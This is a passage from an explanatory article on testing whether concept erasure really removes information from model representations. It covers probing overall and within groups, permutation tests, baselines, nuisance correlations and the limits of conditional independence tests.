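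Most of the CelebA pairs are weakly associated, so the label that defines the groups carries little information about the target, and the overall and within-group scores measure nearly the same thing. Strong association therefore makes a misleading overall test more likely, but it doesn't determine the size of the gap between the two scores. After overall invariance was imposed, the within-outcome score exceeded the overall score by 0.17 for Taiwan credit, where the outcome rates differed by 0.13, but by only 0.07 for COMPAS, where they differed by 0.30.

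These datasets differ in many other ways, but the Dutch census data allow a closer comparison because only the outcome rates changed. When Parikh and colleagues increased the difference in outcome rates between men and women from 0.29 to 0.42, the overall score stayed at 0.52 and the within-outcome score rose from 0.76 to 0.79. Most of the gap between the two scores therefore already existed at the natural rates.

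## How should a claim that information was removed be tested?

People describe the result of an erasure in at least three ways, which are different claims with different tests:

| Claim | What must hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Y cannot be read from R" | R has the same distribution for every value of Y | Probes for Y over all examples |
| "R adds nothing about Y once G is known" | The same, within each group | Probes for Y within each group |
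| "R no longer distinguishes the groups" | R has the same distribution in every group | Probes for G |

In the exclusive-or example, the first and third claims are true and the second is false. If R keeps only the language in the sample where subjects make up 95% of one language's examples and 5% of the other's, only the second is true. If R keeps only grammatical role in a balanced sample, only the third is true. The second and third claims together imply the first, because R then has the same distribution for every combination of Y and G. No other pair implies the remaining claim.

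A claim that information was removed also implies that it was once present, so a test needs scores from before and after the erasure.

### Who will hold the group label?

Which claim matters depends on what the users of R know. A clinic that receives erased X-ray representations knows its own patients' diagnoses, so a hospital that wants to protect those patients needs the second claim. A tool that judges single statements without knowing whether they are negated has only R, so the first claim applies. The third matters if the group itself is sensitive, or if someone needs to know the group to work out Y, as they need to know the suit to name a card.

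A later part of the same network can also have the label. In Othello-GPT, the position in the sequence determines whose turn it is, so later layers can have that label even though a probe trained on all the moves doesn't.

It is often hard to know in advance who will have the label, so He and colleagues give their attacker the true label even if the hospital wouldn't release it. Because this attacker knows at least as much as any recipient could, the test doesn't understate the leak that would occur in use. Testing without the label understates the leak if recipients can look the label up.

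### Four measurements

Before looking at any scores, the tester should write down Y, G, the kinds of probe and the score that will count as a leak. The tester should then split the data into three parts, one for fitting the eraser, one for training and choosing the probes, and one for the final test. All examples from one source should go into the same part. CelebA, for example, has about 20 photographs per person, so a probe trained on some of them could predict the attribute in the others by identifying the person.

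The four measurements are:

1. How well do probes predict Y from R over all examples?
2. How well do they predict Y from R within each group?
3. How well do they predict G from R?
4. How well can one predict Y from G alone?

The first three need both a linear probe and a nonlinear one, such as a small neural network. To test within groups, one can train a separate probe for each group or give a nonlinear probe the label as an input. The fourth is the same for both kinds of probe when G is a category, because a table of each group's most common answer is the best possible predictor. Accuracy can miss information that doesn't change the best guess, so it should be reported with AUROC or logarithmic loss.

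All probes need retraining after erasure. A probe trained on the old representation may fail on the new one simply because the eraser moved the information to a different direction.

The table shows how to read the results, assuming that the probes could read both Y and G before the erasure and that the test set is large. "High" means well above the relevant chance level:

| Y overall | Y within groups | G | What the pattern supports |
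|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | Chance | These probes find neither Y nor G, which is consistent with all three claims. |
| Chance | High | Chance | Y is hidden only from people without the label, as in the exclusive-or. |
| Chance | High | High | Y is still there. A more flexible probe may be able to read it without the label. |
| No better than from G alone | Chance | High | R seems to reveal Y only through the group. |
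| High | High | Chance | The groups are hidden, but Y is not. |
| Imperfect | Perfect | Chance | If Y includes the group, R has lost the part of Y that separates the groups. |
| High | High | High | The erasure removed little or nothing. |

The second-to-last row describes a representation of playing cards that keeps the rank and loses the suit. Someone who made only the second measurement would conclude that nothing had changed, because only the first and third reveal the loss.

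The measurements can also reveal a weak probe. Suppose accuracy is 98% within groups and 95% for predicting the group, but only 60% overall. The 60% then reflects the probe's limits more than the information in R, because a probe that first guessed the group and then used that group's probe would do far better.

### Small groups, averages and fitting data

A probe with 768 weights can fit almost any labelling of a group's 40 examples perfectly without learning anything that generalizes to new ones. Chance accuracy on new examples from that group is therefore weak evidence about R. Using one shared direction with a separate threshold for each group needs far less data, but it would miss a rule that reverses between groups.

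Small test groups also give noisy estimates. On the X-rays, He and colleagues computed a within-diagnosis AUROC only if the test set had at least 20 images with a tube and 20 without in each diagnosis. With exactly 20 of each, a probe that gave random scores would get an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of cases.

An average can hide one leaking group, especially if it weights groups by their number of positive-negative pairs. Suppose group A has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives with an AUROC of 0.50, and group B has 50 of each with an AUROC of 0.95. Group A contributes a million pairs and group B only 2,500, so the average is 0.501, even though the probe still separates positives from negatives well in group B. Reporting every group separately reveals the leak, but the analysis then has to correct for the number of tests. With 24 languages and a 5% significance level, about one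 language will appear to leak by chance even if none do.

As with the chest X-rays, a linear probe's AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE confirms that the software works but doesn't measure what information still leaks.

### How high can a score get by chance?

A permutation test measures how high a probe scores by chance. It shuffles the values of Y among the examples, trains and scores a new probe on the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times. If k of B shuffled scores are at least as high as the score with the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048, so a convincing result takes hundreds of shuffles.

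Shuffling must stay within groups when the claim is about information within groups. In the sample with 95% and 5% subjects, shuffling all 2,000 nouns together would also break the link between role and language, so a probe that detected only the language would easily beat the shuffled probes. Shuffling within each language keeps 950 subjects in one and 50 in the other, so the shuffled probes can use the language too.

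He and colleagues shuffled within groups and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting scores as their threshold. It was about 0.523 for the CelebA faces but 0.578 for the X-rays, which have far fewer examples in the rarest combination. A score of 0.55 would therefore count as a leak for the faces but as noise for the X-rays.

Training a new probe for each shuffle also matters. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compared this with keeping one trained probe and resampling the test examples, which takes less compute. In simulations with nothing to find, resampling gave false positives in up to 9% of runs, compared with 2% to 2.5% for the permutation test. Resampling doesn't capture how much the probe would change with different training data.

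### Floors and ceilings

Chance is often too low a standard, because simple features of the input may already predict the target. Garg proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is the best score from a stated set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the best score from the full input. The share of the available range that a probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Probes of Othello-GPT show why the floor matters. Garg's floor for a disc's colour uses which player placed each disc but ignores captures. It reaches 80% accuracy, while always giving the most common answer reaches 46%. The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74%, which is well above 46% but below the floor. With "mine" and "yours" as the labels, the linear probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%.

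Sometimes a baseline scores so high that a probe's accuracy can't support a conclusion. Probes can predict the age, gender, education and social class of a chatbot's users from the model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The users were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the probe scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the attributes.

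The fourth measurement in tests for conditional leakage is the floor for the overall score, which for AUROC is the imputation ceiling. The chest X-ray results showed that information can leak within groups even when the overall AUROC is below this ceiling.

The ceiling matters because an eraser can't remove information that was never in the input. If blurred photographs don't show whether someone wears earrings, a probe will be at chance with or without erasure. Checking the probe's scores from before the erasure is the simplest way to avoid wrongly attributing that result to the eraser.

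Errors in estimated floors and ceilings affect claims of presence and removal in opposite ways. Garg warns that underestimating either one inflates the share of information that a representation seems to contain, so overestimating either one makes more information seem to have been removed. Garg set the ceiling to 1 for most of the published language-model probes because he couldn't measure it. This is cautious for claims that a model represents something, but it would make removal look greater than it was.

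Braun's work shows how badly an estimated floor can mislead. He wanted to detect whether a language model had trained on a benchmark's questions, so he trained a probe to tell them from similar questions the model hadn't seen. The two sets could also differ in style or topic, so he subtracted a floor from the probe's accuracy, which was the accuracy of a second probe that saw only surface features. In simulations where the sets differed only on the surface, expanding the set of surface features from 96 to 1,200 raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to 99%. With more features and the same data, the surface probe was harder to train, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, and subtracting this lower floor left a difference that looked like memorisation.

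Braun then changed the statistic to compare how accuracy varies across layers, with a baseline from questions that were all unseen. That baseline is also an estimate, and in his tests on real models its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. His one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when he included the uncertainty in the baseline.

### Is the probe reading Y or something that goes with it?

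A probe can be perfectly accurate and still respond to a second property. Klein illustrates this with two scores. The first equals the target T, which is 0 or 1. The second equals T + αN, where N is a nuisance property, also 0 or 1, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the second score is 0 or 0.5 for negatives and 1 or 1.5 for positives. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when N does.

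To measure how much real probes do this, Klein trained many linear probes on data in which the target and the nuisance matched 90% of the time. In one experiment, the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. Klein then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, the edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average difference in score between reviews describing good and bad service.

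Accuracy did not reliably predict a probe's sensitivity to the nuisance. Their rank correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the experiments. Training on data where the two properties were unrelated removed most of the systematic effect in three of the four experiments and reduced it in the fourth, on restaurant reviews.

If a probe for service relies mostly on food, erasing food will make the probe fail even if the service information is untouched, which can lead to a false claim that the information was removed. Retraining the probe after the erasure helps, and so does training it on data where Y is equally common in every group. Where that isn't possible, Klein's results support choosing the probe that does best on the conflicting examples, such as reviews with good food and bad service. For the restaurant reviews, this lowered the average shift from 69% to 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and from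 41% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, while reducing AUROC by about 0.01 or less.

Two language models checked whether each of these edits changed only the nuisance, and they accepted only 41% of the restaurant-review edits. Their agreement was poor to moderate, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that equally accurate probes differ.

### Groups that contain the answer

The most serious objection to within-group testing is that a badly chosen group label can make any property seem readable. Let R be the toss of a fair coin, and let Y be anything unrelated to it that is equally often 0 and 1. Define G as their exclusive-or, so that it is 1 when they differ:

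| R | Y | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe is again 100% accurate within each group, even though R is only a coin toss. A permutation test would confirm this result at any sample size.

These are the same four equally likely cases as in the original exclusive-or example, where R was computed from Y and G. The two situations differ only in where the label came from, so no analysis of the three columns can distinguish them.

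Sorting examples by whether a model answered correctly creates such a label. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions at random. It makes an error when its answer differs from the truth, so the error label is the exclusive-or of the two. Among the errors, the truth is always the opposite of the model's answer, so it can be recovered perfectly from any representation that contains the answer. Keeping only the questions that the model got right has the same effect.

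Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample to a related inference. When a probe can read the right answer from a model's activations on questions the model got wrong, researchers sometimes conclude that the model lost the information on the way to its output. In the counterexample, the right answer Y is 0 or 1, and the activation R equals Y. The model gives the answer "0" a score of 0 and the answer "1" a score of Y − 2, which is −2 or −1, so it always answers "0" and is wrong whenever Y is 1. A probe on R is right on every error, but the model has not lost the information, because the score for "1" still determines Y.

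They also ran the comparison on a real model, Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt assigned tasks to six names and then asked for the task of one of them. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe on its last internal state was right 14.0% of the time and a probe on its output scores 18.1%. The difference in logarithmic loss between the two probes was indistinguishable from zero. The probes had only 20 training examples per answer, so they could have missed a small loss of information, but the result does not support the idea that information about the answer was lost in the output.

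To meet the objection, researchers must fix G in advance, without using R or the model's answers. The language of a sentence, the move number in an Othello game and a doctor's diagnosis all qualify. G may still be statistically related to R and Y, as the diagnosis is, because the requirement only concerns how G is determined.

Here too, it matters who will know the group label. Sorting a model's answers into right and wrong requires already knowing the truth, so a high score within those groups doesn't show that anyone could recover the removed information. But a clinic knows its patients' diagnoses, so a high score within diagnoses means there is a real risk that the clinic could recover it.

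The objection applies only when the group label G draws on both R and Y. If G is computed from R alone, or from Y alone as a card's suit is, then I(R;Y|G) is at most I(R;Y), so the grouping can't create information about Y. But a label computed from R can still make a linear probe look better than it is. Suppose Y is whether two numbers in R have the same sign, which no linear probe can determine. If we group the examples by the sign of the first number, a linear probe can read Y from the second number in each group. R contained the information all along, but the grouping performed the nonlinear step that the probe couldn't.

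The position in the text where researchers record R matters for the same reason. Braun recorded it before the answer to a question appeared. A representation recorded after the answer can reflect whether the model assigns the right answer a high probability, and training on the question would change that. The probe would then detect the inflated test score instead of providing independent evidence of its cause.

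### What a test can't show

A conditional independence test checks the claim that R adds no information about Y once G is known. The test should rarely reject a true claim, say at most 5% of the time, and should usually detect a leak when the claim is false.

With a few groups, one can test each group separately and combine the results, shuffling within groups to control false alarms. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that for any label with separate, countable values, there are tests that keep false alarms below the chosen rate at every sample size and converge on the right verdict as the data grow.

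Shuffling stops working when examples rarely share a label. If every patient is a separate group with one scan, there is nothing to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that testing is inherently difficult when the chance of seeing the same label twice is very small.

With a continuous label, such as an exact blood pressure, the problem has no general solution. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example in which R and Y are each the thirtieth decimal digit of G plus separate random noise. G contains the digit, so R adds nothing about Y once G is known. But R and Y rise and fall together, and G seems unrelated to this pattern, so R seems to add a lot.

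Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this can always happen. For any given test, every real leak has a harmless case that the test cannot distinguish from it. A test that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of samples in every harmless case therefore detects each real leak in at most 5% of samples, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

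Sutherland shows that the general problem remains even if the false-alarm rate only has to settle at 5% or below eventually in each harmless case, with no single sample size that is enough for all of them. However much data there is, every such test still has leaks that it detects hardly more than 5% of the time. But some of these tests eventually detect every leak above a chosen strength.

The solution is to assume something about the data, for instance that R and Y change only gradually with blood pressure. Sorting patients into ranges relies on this assumption. But if R and Y both rise with blood pressure, they will still rise together within a range of 120 to 140, and a test may wrongly count this as a leak. He, Pogodin and colleagues find that such errors in estimating how R and Y depend on G matter more in practice than hidden digits.

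Even with two groups and a valid test, a null result doesn't prove that the information was removed. Suppose that Y is balanced within a group, and that R reveals it completely for 1% of people and not at all for the rest. The best possible accuracy is then 50.5%, and distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes 40,000 test examples. With 400 examples, an accuracy of 50% only shows that this probe's true accuracy is probably between 45% and 55%. A different probe might also do better, and it's impossible to test every probe.

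Braun's test found no sign of contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the benchmark questions. Either the training left no trace in the representations or the test was too weak to find it, and we can't tell which from this null result.

It is easier to support a claim about a limit, such as the claim that no probe of a stated kind has a within-group AUROC above 0.55. The test is whether the whole confidence interval lies below a limit fixed in advance, in every group. Klein used the same logic to decide which probes were equally accurate, requiring the confidence interval for their difference to lie within 0.01 of zero.

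The stronger claim, that R adds no information about Y beyond G, needs an argument about how R was produced. If a program replaces every representation with the fixed average for its group, the result depends only on G, so it can't add any information about Y once G is known.
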